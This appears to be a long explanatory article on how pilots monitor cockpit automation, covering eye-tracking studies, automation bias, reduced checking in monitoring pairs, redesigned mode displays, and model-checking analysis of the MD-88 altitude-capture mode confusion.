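| Looked at the wrong mode and took no action | 9 | 45% |
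| Neither corrected the mode nor, apparently, looked at it | 7 | 35% |

By a rough calculation, better scanning would have helped only a little. If all four successful pilots looked at the mode, then 13 of the 20 pilots looked, and four of those 13, or 31%, acted correctly. If training had persuaded the other seven to look, and they had done as well as the 13, about two more would have caught the problem, for a total of about six. These are small numbers from a single event, and an easier abbreviation might have given quite a different result.

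It's also unclear what went wrong for the nine. VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH differ only in their last three letters, so a pilot could read only "VNAV". Or the pilot could read the whole label correctly and not know that the aircraft would stay level. The experimenters asked the pilots how each of these modes behaves, to find out whether they knew enough to act on what they saw. A clearer label would help with the first problem, but the second calls for more training or an aircraft with fewer modes to learn. Some of the redesigned displays in the next section are meant to reduce the number of modes pilots have to learn.

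### What a fixation can and cannot prove

Randall Mumaw worked on the 2007 experiment, and his later paper with Dorrit Billman is partly a warning about how airlines might use such data. Several airlines had become interested in using eye trackers to grade pilots' monitoring. Mumaw and Billman think the trackers are useful but object to using them as the only measure.

A fixation, the moment when the eyes rest on one spot, does not guarantee attention. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots thought about unrelated things while looking at their instruments. Pilots can also be attending to something they hear, such as a complicated clearance change over the radio. And people who look for one thing overlook others in the same place. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, close to half of the viewers who were following the action in a video did not notice a person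 in a gorilla suit walk through it. A pilot who expects the flaps to be set for take-off can look at the indicator and see that setting even when they are not.

Eye tracking can also underestimate what pilots notice. In the published abstract, Mumaw and Billman note that operators may be aware of things they never looked at directly. Peripheral vision picks up a rapidly moving altitude scale or the other pilot's arm reaching for the panel, but a tracker would record no fixation on either.

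Mumaw and Billman recommend combining the eye data with other evidence. Researchers can pause the simulator, hide the displays and ask for the current value, or ask pilots to say aloud whatever differs from what they expected. They can also test whether a pilot knows what a mode does. Mumaw and Billman suggest the best evidence may be the pilot's control actions, though they would still want to check understanding separately. For example, a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has almost certainly looked, noticed and understood.

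Both authors were also on the team for *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues), which put some of this into practice. The study tested 19 first officers of an American airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each acted as the pilot monitoring, while a captain working with the researchers made scripted mistakes, such as calling for the flaps too early or choosing an unsuitable mode. Each first officer faced 15 such problems over four flights, with an hour of training in the middle.

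The team judged success by what the first officers said and did. In one problem, a speed restriction made it almost impossible to reach the next waypoint at the right altitude, and a pilot succeeded by noticing and mentioning this. The eye data helped explain the difference, as successful pilots shifted their gaze more than unsuccessful ones towards whichever display held the relevant information, the flight display or the map. Zaal and colleagues therefore question how far airlines can train pilots in a fixed pattern of looking.

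The comparison is exploratory because the team set no hypotheses for this part in advance and analysed only four of the problems. The eye tracker also counted the whole flight display as a single area. It could not distinguish a look at the annunciator from a look at the airspeed, so the study did not directly measure how often these pilots read the modes. The only hypothesis the airline had specified beforehand was that pilots would spend more time looking at the flight display when the flight director was on, but they tended to spend less.

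### "Inadequate monitoring"

Accident investigators seldom have data on where the pilots were looking. The NTSB found inadequate monitoring at San Francisco, as it had in many earlier accidents. In 1994 the board had already reported inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents that involved the crew. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, objects that investigators reach such findings without any record of how the pilots were monitoring. They infer that the monitoring was inadequate because the crew missed something that, in hindsight, could have warned them.

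The inference also assumes that adequate monitoring was possible. Jarvis points out that British guidance told pilots to watch the instruments under autopilot as they would when flying by hand, although studies had repeatedly found that pilots don't do this. If nearly every competent crew scans the same way, the crew that crashed may have scanned normally and met a rare event while looking elsewhere. To tell whether the crew's scanning was unusual, an investigator would need to know how often crews with the same habits land safely.

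The objection is weaker when there is independent evidence of what a pilot knew. At San Francisco, the investigators had the pilot's account of what he expected from the autothrottle. And a finding that a crew missed a falling airspeed is still correct, whatever term is used for it. But an airline can't tell from "inadequate monitoring" whether to change the pilots' scanning, their training or the display. Mumaw and Billman report that an American industry team analysed 18 events in which crews lost track of the aircraft's state, and found that attention had moved away from the flight path in every one. The team also found poor alerts, failed sensors and misunderstandings of the automation.

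Jarvis then studied normal crews. He fitted eye-tracking glasses to 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines and had them fly arrivals into Heathrow in a simulator, with realistic radio traffic. Each pilot took both roles, with and without the autopilot. He added up how long they looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, and at the navigation display during 375 seconds of each flight.

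| Role and condition | Attitude indicator, seconds of 375 | Navigation display, seconds of 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, by hand | 212.8 | 18.0 |
| Pilot flying, autopilot on | 47.8 | 52.5 |
| Pilot monitoring, other pilot flying by hand | 58.5 | 36.4 |
| Pilot monitoring, autopilot on | 39.8 | 50.5 |

When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying spent 13% of the segment looking at the attitude indicator, down from 57%. The pilot monitoring also looked at the attitude indicator less and at the navigation display more. With the autopilot on, the two pilots did not differ significantly in how long they looked at either instrument. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests that it may explain some of the accidents that investigators attribute to inadequate monitoring.

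Jarvis's result bears on how much a second pilot helps, because the same training and automation may lead both pilots to look in the same places and so miss the mode for the same reason. His totals don't show how often both miss it at once, since two pilots could each spend 12% of the time on an instrument but look at it at different times, and he did not measure looks at the annunciator. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that one pilot will read the mode whenever the other doesn't.

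Rosenkrans quotes reports that pilots filed with NASA in 2007, some of which describe what happened after both pilots missed a mode change. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. Light turbulence masked the slow climb. The altitude alerter went off at 34,250 feet, and the first officer flew the aircraft back down. The alerter worked because the selected altitude was still correct and the aircraft had left it.

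In the other, a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The flight director dropped out of the mode that follows the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft turned past the heading until an air traffic controller intervened, and the captain estimated the total deviation at about 70 degrees. The controller knew the heading she had assigned, but she could compare it only with where the aircraft was already going.

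## Experiments with other displays and with a second monitor

To catch mode changes that both pilots might overlook, an airline can try a different display or another person to watch it. Researchers have tested both remedies in the laboratory. Some redesigned displays made the automation easier to follow, but few of the experiments tested whether people caught errors. A second person monitoring has helped less than a simple calculation predicts, partly because people tend to check less when they know a colleague is checking too.

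### Feeling the automation's command

A person steering a machine by hand knows the command she is giving it, while a supervisor usually sees only the result. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether supervisors follow an automated system better when they can feel or see its command.

Ten participants watched a cursor chase one of three moving targets. They could see the actual state but had to infer the active target, which they indicated by pressing a key. An experimenter behind a screen acted as the automation and steered the cursor with a joystick. In the touch condition, the participant rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the experimenter's. In the sight condition, the participant only watched the second joystick move. In the last condition, it stayed still.

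The command is useful because it depends on the distance to the target. If the automation sets the cursor's speed in proportion to that distance, then

command = K × (target − cursor), so target = cursor + command ÷ K

Gilbert and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for a reaction delay and used a K of 4.3 per second. At that K, a command of 8.6 centimetres a second to the right means that the target is 2 centimetres to the right of the cursor. Without the command, the supervisor's best guess of the target's position is the cursor's position. Using the command reduced the typical error of the guess by 30% in the simulation.

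The participants gained much less.

| Display of the command | Share of time with the correct target selected | Delay in following a switch of target | Experimenter's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds | 1.15 |
| By sight | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds | 1.57 |
| By touch | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds | 1.45 |

Only the difference in accuracy between touch and sight was statistically significant, at about three seconds in a 90-second trial. The type of display explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy (generalised eta squared 0.046). Participants said they had ignored the joystick when they could only see it, or that it had distracted them.

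The comparison was also uneven, because participants had practised the task with touch but not with the joystick in view. But the experimenter steered most accurately when the joysticks were not linked, which made the task easier in the condition without a command display. The joystick also set the cursor's speed, so an attentive participant could already read the command from the screen. Feeling the command might help more with a machine that responds slowly, such as a large aircraft. The experiment measured how well participants identified the active target, and they never had to judge whether it was the right one.

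### Moving the mode closer to the number

Several proposals for cockpits follow the proximity compatibility principle, under which designers place information close together if people have to combine it. Pilots check speed and altitude constantly but often miss changes in the mode labels above them. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) therefore drew a green border around the speed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it.

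The 20 participants had between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience. They watched a simulated Boeing 777 approach to Gatwick on two versions of the display, one with the borders and one without. They had to call out every mode change, every 10-knot change in speed and every 100-foot change in altitude. The approach included mode changes that pilots would be unlikely to expect.

With the borders, participants called out 4.8 mode changes on average, compared with 3.5 without them. The difference is large, at 1.2 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The published p-value of 0.023 may be a misprint, because the t statistic of 5.6 would give a value far below 0.001. If each new label in the published sequence counts as a separate change, there were six changes, and the borders raised detection from 58% to 80%. With the borders, the average look also fell from 0.46 to 0.39 seconds, and participants'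 rating of mental demand fell from 58 to 51 out of 100.

This experiment did test whether people noticed changes, but not whether they understood them. Participants also knew they had to report mode changes, so they had a reason to look for them.

The borders might have helped at San Francisco, where the one around the airspeed should have disappeared when the automation stopped controlling it, although a missing border may be hard to notice. They might not have helped the Boeing 747 pilots whose aircraft stayed in VNAV ALT. The automation controls altitude in both that mode and the one they needed, so the borders could have looked the same.

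An earlier test of the borders involved 12 pilots, eight aerospace engineers and five flight scenarios. The results covered only gaze and workload. With the borders, participants' glances were shorter and they rated the workload lower (partial eta squared 0.30 and 0.42). Pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not differ significantly between the displays, whereas in the 2020 experiment pupils were clearly smaller with the borders.

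Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, moved the mode labels to the selector panel. They used a Boeing 747 simulator and 19 participants, including professional pilots, private pilots and engineers. Participants' pupils were smaller and their glances shorter with the labels on the panel, but the published abstract gives no effect sizes. These measures cannot show whether anyone would have noticed a wrong mode.

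The two designs apply the same principle but put the mode next to different values. The borders surround the actual state, while the labels on the selector panel are next to the selected setting. Neither design adds a new source of data, so an error in the mode signal would probably appear in both places.

A more prominent display can also take attention away from the others. In *The Investigation of Visual Scan Patterns to Different Types of Messages*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a cockpit alert display that showed the instructions for an engine fire together with the warning. Their 24 participants looked at the alert display 21.3 times on average, up from 3.3 with the standard version, and at the main flight display 5.8 times, down from 19.0. The total number of looks at the three main displays hardly changed. A border adds no text to read, so it would probably distract pilots less,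 but counting the mode changes they call out would not show whether they had stopped looking at something else.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid failed to report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows an incorrect instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

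In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond, but it missed six of the 100 events. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while the students without it missed 0.18.

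The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would conclude that the aid had made monitoring safer, even though people had become much worse at catching the events it missed.

Excessive trust does not fully explain the omissions. The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They also knew that the gauges and map were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six incorrect instructions.

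Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable source. This suggests that the commission errors in the earlier experiment came mainly from failing to check. If so, even an accurate second display will help little if people have to go looking for it.

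Experienced pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits in simulated flights with automation faults. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they sometimes remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who relies on a pilot's memory may therefore wrongly conclude that the pilot checked an indication.

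Complacency is a closely related term for inadequate monitoring of automation, especially automation that has worked well for a long time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe it as a learned habit in which people check, find nothing wrong and gradually check less. Their experiment only partly supports this. Over about 48 minutes with automation that never failed, people working alone checked slightly more often as time went on, perhaps because they became quicker at the task. Checking declined only among people who believed a partner was also checking.

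### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka's report also describes an experiment with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, which appears to be the one in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). In each pair, both students had to watch the same screen. The "pilot" made all the responses, and the "co-pilot" also did multiplication problems to simulate other cockpit work.

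Participants missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people's misses were independent, both should miss the same event about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large.

Pairs also followed as many incorrect instructions as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling participants that they must verify made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error to them in advance reduced the average number of commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions.

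It's hard to tell why the second student was so little help. The co-pilot may have been busy with the multiplication, both may have looked at the same parts of the screen, or each may have relied on the other. Skitka did not measure how often each person checked.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did measure this, with 36 participants in Berlin who supervised an automated chemical plant. For each reaction chamber, the automation displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it would take. Participants could open two readings to check the diagnosis, or skip the check and carry on with their other tasks. Some worked alone, while others had a partner at a separate workstation behind a partition. The experimenters told the pairs not to talk and said that only the team's combined result would count.

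| Who checked | Complete checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 125.0 | 87% |
| At least one of two people, if both had checked as often as people working alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

People working in pairs each checked significantly less than people working alone. Together, the pairs did somewhat better than individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues concluded that reduced effort can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

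### Why people check less in pairs

Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. A common explanation is that people work harder when they expect their own effort to affect the result. Someone who knows a capable partner is checking the same item may reasonably think her own check will add little, and the partner can reason the same way about her.

The usual calculation for two independent checks also assumes that each person misses no more than she would alone, which separate displays cannot ensure. At the 41% skip rate in the Berlin experiment, both members of a pair would skip the same check 17% of the time by chance. They did so 13% of the time, so their lapses did not coincide unusually often. But both put in less effort because they knew they had a partner.

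The size of this effect decides whether the second person is worth having. If misses coincide only by chance, a pair does no better than one person when

(miss rate of each member of the pair)² = miss rate of a person alone

For someone who misses 10% of errors alone, the limit is about 32%. If working in a pair raises each member's miss rate from 10% to 20%, the pair together misses 4% of errors. That is better than 10%, but four times the 1% that the usual calculation predicts. In the Berlin experiment, people working alone skipped 22% of checks, which puts the limit at 47%. Members of pairs skipped 41%, not far below that limit.

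Skipped checks matter only if they lead people to miss faults. Cymek's later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured missed faults directly. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even the pairs' combined results were no better than those of individuals.

If partners miss failures independently, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a partner only when a person alone finds about 89% of failures. If a person alone finds 60%, for example, each member of a pair would find 45%, and the pair would find 70% between them. The participants working alone may therefore have found most of the failures already, or the partners may have tended to miss the same ones.

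In the 2018 experiments, when members of pairs expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and together the pairs outperformed individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had already found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* that people checked more when they expected individual feedback.

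The evidence from pilots is less clear. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Hospitals that ask two nurses to check a pump setting must also work out how to make each nurse responsible for her own check.

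People do not reduce their effort with every partner. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, published in 2024, earlier experiments found no social loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. A colleague's good record may therefore make her check less useful as a safeguard, because others stop checking her work.

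The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected the same boards. According to Reynolds, the participants were 42 students, and Gizmodo reports that those who received boards from the robot spotted fewer defects. An internal monitor could affect its human supervisor in the same way, since the supervisor knows that the monitor has already checked the system.

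### Rare faults and short sessions

Supervisors outside the laboratory may work for months without seeing a serious fault. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 errors in 67 minutes. Such frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, so the experiment may underestimate how much people would miss with an aid that hardly ever fails. The Berlin experiment in 2016 avoided this problem by having no faults, but it could count only checks, not detections of faults.

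Researchers have a practical reason to use frequent faults, since several faults per person make a small experiment more informative. If a new display halved the share of people who miss a fault, from 40% to 20%, an experiment with only one fault per participant would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The display experiments had between 10 and 24 participants in total. The drawback of using several faults is that participants know what to expect after the first one.

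Short sessions with students may also misrepresent how experienced staff share work. Cymek told Robohub that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and that researchers need to test skilled workers in their real workplaces. Participants in a laboratory know someone is watching them, which probably makes them more careful. But pilots have much more at stake than students earning course credit, which could make pilots check more than the students did.

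The two people in each of Skitka's crews and each of the 2016 Berlin pairs also judged the same information by the same rules. Neither experiment tested a second person with her own record of the instruction, such as a controller who knows the clearance she gave. The controller could still check less carefully if she assumes that the pilots have already checked.

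## The MD-88 that climbed through its selected altitude

At San Francisco the automation stopped acting on a correctly selected speed, and an autopilot can do the same with an altitude. *Oops, It Didn't Arm* (1995), by Everett Palmer of NASA, describes a captain in a flight simulator who set the correct altitude. The autopilot began to level off, but the captain then turned a wheel that cancelled the levelling-off. The computer scientist John Rushby later showed how designers could search for such traps automatically, before anyone flies the aircraft.

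### A tenth of a second

The event comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88, a later airliner developed from the DC-9. The researchers observed five altitude deviations. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes this one step by step.

The crew had broken off a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture.

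| Moment | What happened | Active vertical mode | Armed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 2,100 feet | The captain selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Altitude |
| Passing 4,000 feet | He pressed a button to climb at a constant airspeed instead | Airspeed | Altitude |
| Three seconds later | The autopilot began to level off | Altitude capture | None |
| A tenth of a second after that | He turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | None |
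| Passing 5,000 feet | He noticed and pressed the altitude hold button | Altitude hold | None |

"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude".

While altitude capture is armed, the pilot can switch between vertical speed and airspeed modes, and the aircraft will still stop at 5,000 feet. But the autopilot disarms the capture as soon as it starts levelling off. If the pilot turns the wheel after that, the autopilot goes back to vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb.

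The instructed and selected altitudes were both 5,000 feet, so a controller who could see the selected altitude on her screen would have found nothing wrong. The voice warning did not prevent the deviation either.

Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, describes a similar trap on the MD-80, the family that includes the MD-88. In his version, adjusting the vertical speed removed the selected altitude from the window. Rushby's account mentions no such change, and the voice warning suggests that 5,000 was still selected. The difference matters because anyone else watching the setting would have seen a problem if the window were blank, but not if it still showed 5,000.

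On the flight mode annunciator, the armed altitude label disappeared when the capture began. A tenth of a second is too short to see that and stop a hand already moving, so even perfect scanning would not have prevented the captain's action, though it might have helped afterwards. The aircraft was probably at 4,100 or 4,200 feet by then, and at 4,000 feet a minute it needed 12 to 14 seconds to reach 5,000. In that time, a pilot who looked at the blank space and knew what it meant could have armed the capture again.

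The moment when a capture begins is also hard to predict. In a training program for a different autopilot, Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, describe a capture that follows a gentle curve with an acceleration of 0.03 g, or about 0.97 feet per second squared. The height needed to level off is roughly

height = (vertical speed)² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

At 2,000 feet a minute, this puts the start of the capture about 575 feet from the selected altitude, and at 4,000 feet a minute, about 2,300 feet. Doubling the rate of climb quadruples that distance, so a pilot can't memorize a single distance at which to leave the wheel alone.

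### Running the autopilot and the pilot's model together

Rushby's method starts from the idea that operators use a mental model, a simplified picture of how a machine behaves, to predict what their actions will do. He assumed that a pilot might plausibly believe that this autopilot's vertical mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and that altitude capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot would also expect the capture, once armed, to stay in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

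He then described both the autopilot and the pilot's model as state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A small version based on his has three autopilot states and two states in the pilot's model, and ends when the aircraft levels off. Arming the capture a second time has no effect in this version, which keeps it small.

| State | Pilot arms capture | Pilot turns the wheel | Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet |
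|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot: no capture | Armed | No change | No change | No change |
| Autopilot: armed | No change | No change | Capturing | Level |
| Autopilot: capturing | No change | No capture | No change | Level |
| Pilot's model: no limit | Limit at 5,000 | No change | No change | No change |
| Pilot's model: limit at 5,000 | No change | No change | No change | Level |

The two machines can have different states and still agree, as long as the pilot's model has a limit exactly when the autopilot is either armed or capturing. The pilot can safely ignore the difference between armed and capturing if it never affects what happens next.

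The search for a mismatch starts both machines with no capture and no limit, then applies every possible event to both. Of the possible first events, only arming changes anything, and the machines still match afterward. A second event can then start the capture, and they still match, but a third can produce a mismatch.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No capture | No limit | Yes |
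| Pilot arms capture | Armed | Limit at 5,000 | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | Capturing | Limit at 5,000 | Yes |
| Pilot turns the wheel | No capture | Limit at 5,000 | No |

No sequence of one or two events produces a mismatch, so this is the shortest path to one. When the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, the pilot expects it to level off, but it keeps climbing. The captain's remark also fits the assumed model, which has no separate capturing state. Under that model, the aircraft can fail to level off only if the capture never armed. In fact, the capture had armed and the autopilot had disarmed it.

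Engineers call this kind of exhaustive search model checking and routinely use it on computer hardware and communication protocols. Rushby used Murphi, a Stanford program, which returned the same three events in 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz computer. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) shows the comparison as a set of diagrams that start from level flight. Their path has one more event, because the pilot first has to select vertical speed to begin climbing. Palmer also used Murphi to analyse an automation surprise in *Murphi busts an altitude* (1999).

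A test pilot in a simulator can try only a small share of the possible sequences. The search covers all of them, but only in a much simpler system. Rushby left out speeds, climb rates and exact altitudes, and even allowed sequences that could not happen in flight, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. These extra sequences can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real mismatch. Omitting a mode or button that the real autopilot has could hide a mismatch, and Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilots.

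### Each repair created another surprise

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already found the trap by manually examining a formal description of the autopilot. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached the selected altitude and the autopilot switched to altitude hold, so that turning the wheel would no longer cancel the capture.

When Rushby translated this repair into his version and ran the search again, he found a new mismatch. Suppose a pilot arms a capture at 5,000 feet, then presses altitude hold at 3,000 feet on the way up. The repaired autopilot would disarm the capture. If the pilot then resumed the climb, she would expect the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, but it would keep climbing.

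Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the capture. This led to a third mismatch. If the pilot disarms the capture by pressing its button again after the autopilot has begun to level off, the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button while leveling off, and the search found no more mismatches.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the design, and that the autopilot might switch rapidly back and forth between modes. For example, turning the wheel close to the selected altitude would take the autopilot out of capture mode and immediately meet the conditions for entering it again. They did their analysis by hand and did not report the problem with altitude hold. A careful reviewer might still have noticed it in an autopilot this small, but a real autopilot has far more rules that can interact.

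Rushby also tested a display, a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed. He added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time. If the pilot looked at the light before every action, she could always predict the result.

This favourable result depends on a simplification. In Rushby's rules, the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so the mode cannot change in between. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. If he had checked the annunciator first, he would probably have read that the capture was armed and still cancelled it. The repaired autopilot is safer partly because the light stays on until the aircraft levels off, so a recent reading is out of date far less often.

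### Leveson's list of design features

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues looked for problems in the design before making detailed assumptions about the pilot. They identified six features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them. The list later grew to about 15.

| Feature | Example |
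|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One window shows either a descent angle or a rate of descent, as in the A320 at Strasbourg |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The pilot has to act when the aircraft is too fast, but the automation acts when it is too slow |
| Indirect mode change | The autopilot begins to capture an altitude without a command at that moment |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The automation stops a descent while the annunciator stays the same |
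| Limits on the operator's authority | After a Boeing 737 has captured the landing beam, the pilot can't leave approach mode by pressing its button again |
| Unintended side effects | Turning a wheel to climb faster also cancels the levelling-off |

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the list to a flight computer that they had partly invented, starting from an MD-11 pilot's guide. When the aircraft is more than five knots too fast during a descent, the pilot is supposed to extend the speed brakes. If the aircraft still exceeds a speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where the limit begins, the computer makes that altitude the new target and stops the descent. It resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit.

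The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the annunciator does not change. The active target now differs from the programmed one, and the display does not show the new mode. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and restarts. This would leave the indirect mode change in place but make it easier to notice.

A designer can use the list early, with little more than a description of the modes. But the list also flags much useful automation, since an autopilot that levels off by itself changes mode without a command every time. A search with an explicit model of the pilot can show which of these changes leads to a wrong prediction, and by what sequence. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, one lesson of Leveson and Palmer's earlier work was that a formal description of the software is not enough without a simple model of how its user sees it.

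### What a display has to distinguish

Asaf Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann developed a criterion for adequate displays that considers the machine, the display and the user's model of the machine together. The display and model are adequate if the user can always tell which relevant mode the machine is in and predict which mode their next action will produce. They fail in three cases: when they indicate the wrong mode, when they omit a relevant change that the machine can make, and when they indicate a change that it will not make.

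An adequate display may therefore leave out many internal states. It can give two states the same label if every event leads from both to results that the user doesn't need to tell apart. The MD-88's armed and capturing states don't meet this condition, because turning the wheel cancels the capturing state but leaves the armed state unchanged. A display that showed only "climbing to 5,000" in both states would be inadequate even if it were easy to read.

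The MD-88's annunciator distinguished the two states, but the mental model attributed to the pilot did not include this difference, and the display changed too late for the pilot to read it. The autopilot annunciator that Sherry and colleagues describe was worse because it could show the same pair of labels whether the aircraft would stop at the assigned altitude or fly away from it. A pilot had to work out which would happen from other cues on the flight display.

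Sherry and colleagues added the missing information to their training program as a label beside each control. The label shows what the control will do in the current situation, and changes as the aircraft enters the capture region. The labels fade out as training progresses, because the real cockpit has none. They planned to compare pilots trained this way with pilots who learned from the usual manuals, but the paper gives no results.

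### The MD-11's 289 rules

Pilots can form an accurate model of an autopilot only if someone teaches them its rules. According to Riley, researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. The researchers also found that similar-looking annunciations could accompany very different flight paths.

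Riley gives this finding second-hand and does not say how many of the missing rules matter in ordinary flying. Some may cover rare conditions, and others may have effects that pilots would expect anyway. A manual with all 289 rules might be too long to learn. Still, a pilot who studied all the training material could not have predicted every mode change, and an instructor could not fairly blame her for missing an undocumented one.

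The number of rules grows because the autopilot controls several things at once. Sherry and colleagues describe an autopilot's behaviour with five outputs: the targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed, and the methods of controlling thrust and pitch. The altitude target can be the value in the window, the current altitude or none. Multiplying the options for all five outputs gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, although the autopilot allows only some of them.

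Designers could also reduce what pilots have to learn. Riley led a Honeywell team that built an interface in which pilots enter commands in the same form as air traffic control clearances. Ten pilots who tested it entered route changes in about half the time they needed with a graphical planning tool. Riley was assessing his own design, and he reports on learning and speed but not on how often pilots mistook a mode.

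### How much depends on the assumed model

The MD-88 result depends on both the autopilot and what the analyst assumes the pilot knows. If the imagined pilot also knows that the wheel cancels a capture in progress, the search finds no mismatch, even though the autopilot is unchanged. An analyst who copied all the autopilot's rules into the pilot's model would never find a confusion in any design.

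Rushby answers that the method looks for errors and does not try to prove their absence. The model only has to be plausible, and analysts can take it from training material or from simple expectations, such as that pressing a button twice should undo its effect. He also proposes using the model's size as a warning, since a system may be too complex to operate reliably if the simplest model that avoids surprises needs many states. This is a sensible response to the problem of copying, but someone still has to decide how many states a busy pilot can remember.

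The search also does not account for whether the pilot remembers the right model at the right moment or has enough attention left to use it. Wang and Pinto regard people as the hardest part of such an analysis to model. Engineers can describe the machine because they design it, and they can model the environment from knowledge of the field. A model of the operator has to include psychological and social factors that are difficult to write as rules.

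A mismatch also doesn't show how often pilots will encounter it, since the three-event path would look the same whether they followed it every week or once in a century. Other evidence shows that the MD-88's trap affected real flights. Rodriguez and colleagues mention many pilot reports of the error, and Riley says that it caused a number of altitude deviations when the aircraft first entered service.

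Simulator studies are better at showing how often pilots are likely to err in a particular situation. Riley describes one by Sarter and Woods in which 18 pilots had to abandon a landing in an Airbus A320 below 100 feet. Above that height the automatic thrust would have stayed on, but below it the same lever position switched automatic thrust off and commanded full thrust. Only one pilot stayed within the flap speed limit, and he did it by turning off all the automation. A search could find the different behaviour below 100 feet, but not that 17 of 18 pilots would have trouble with it.

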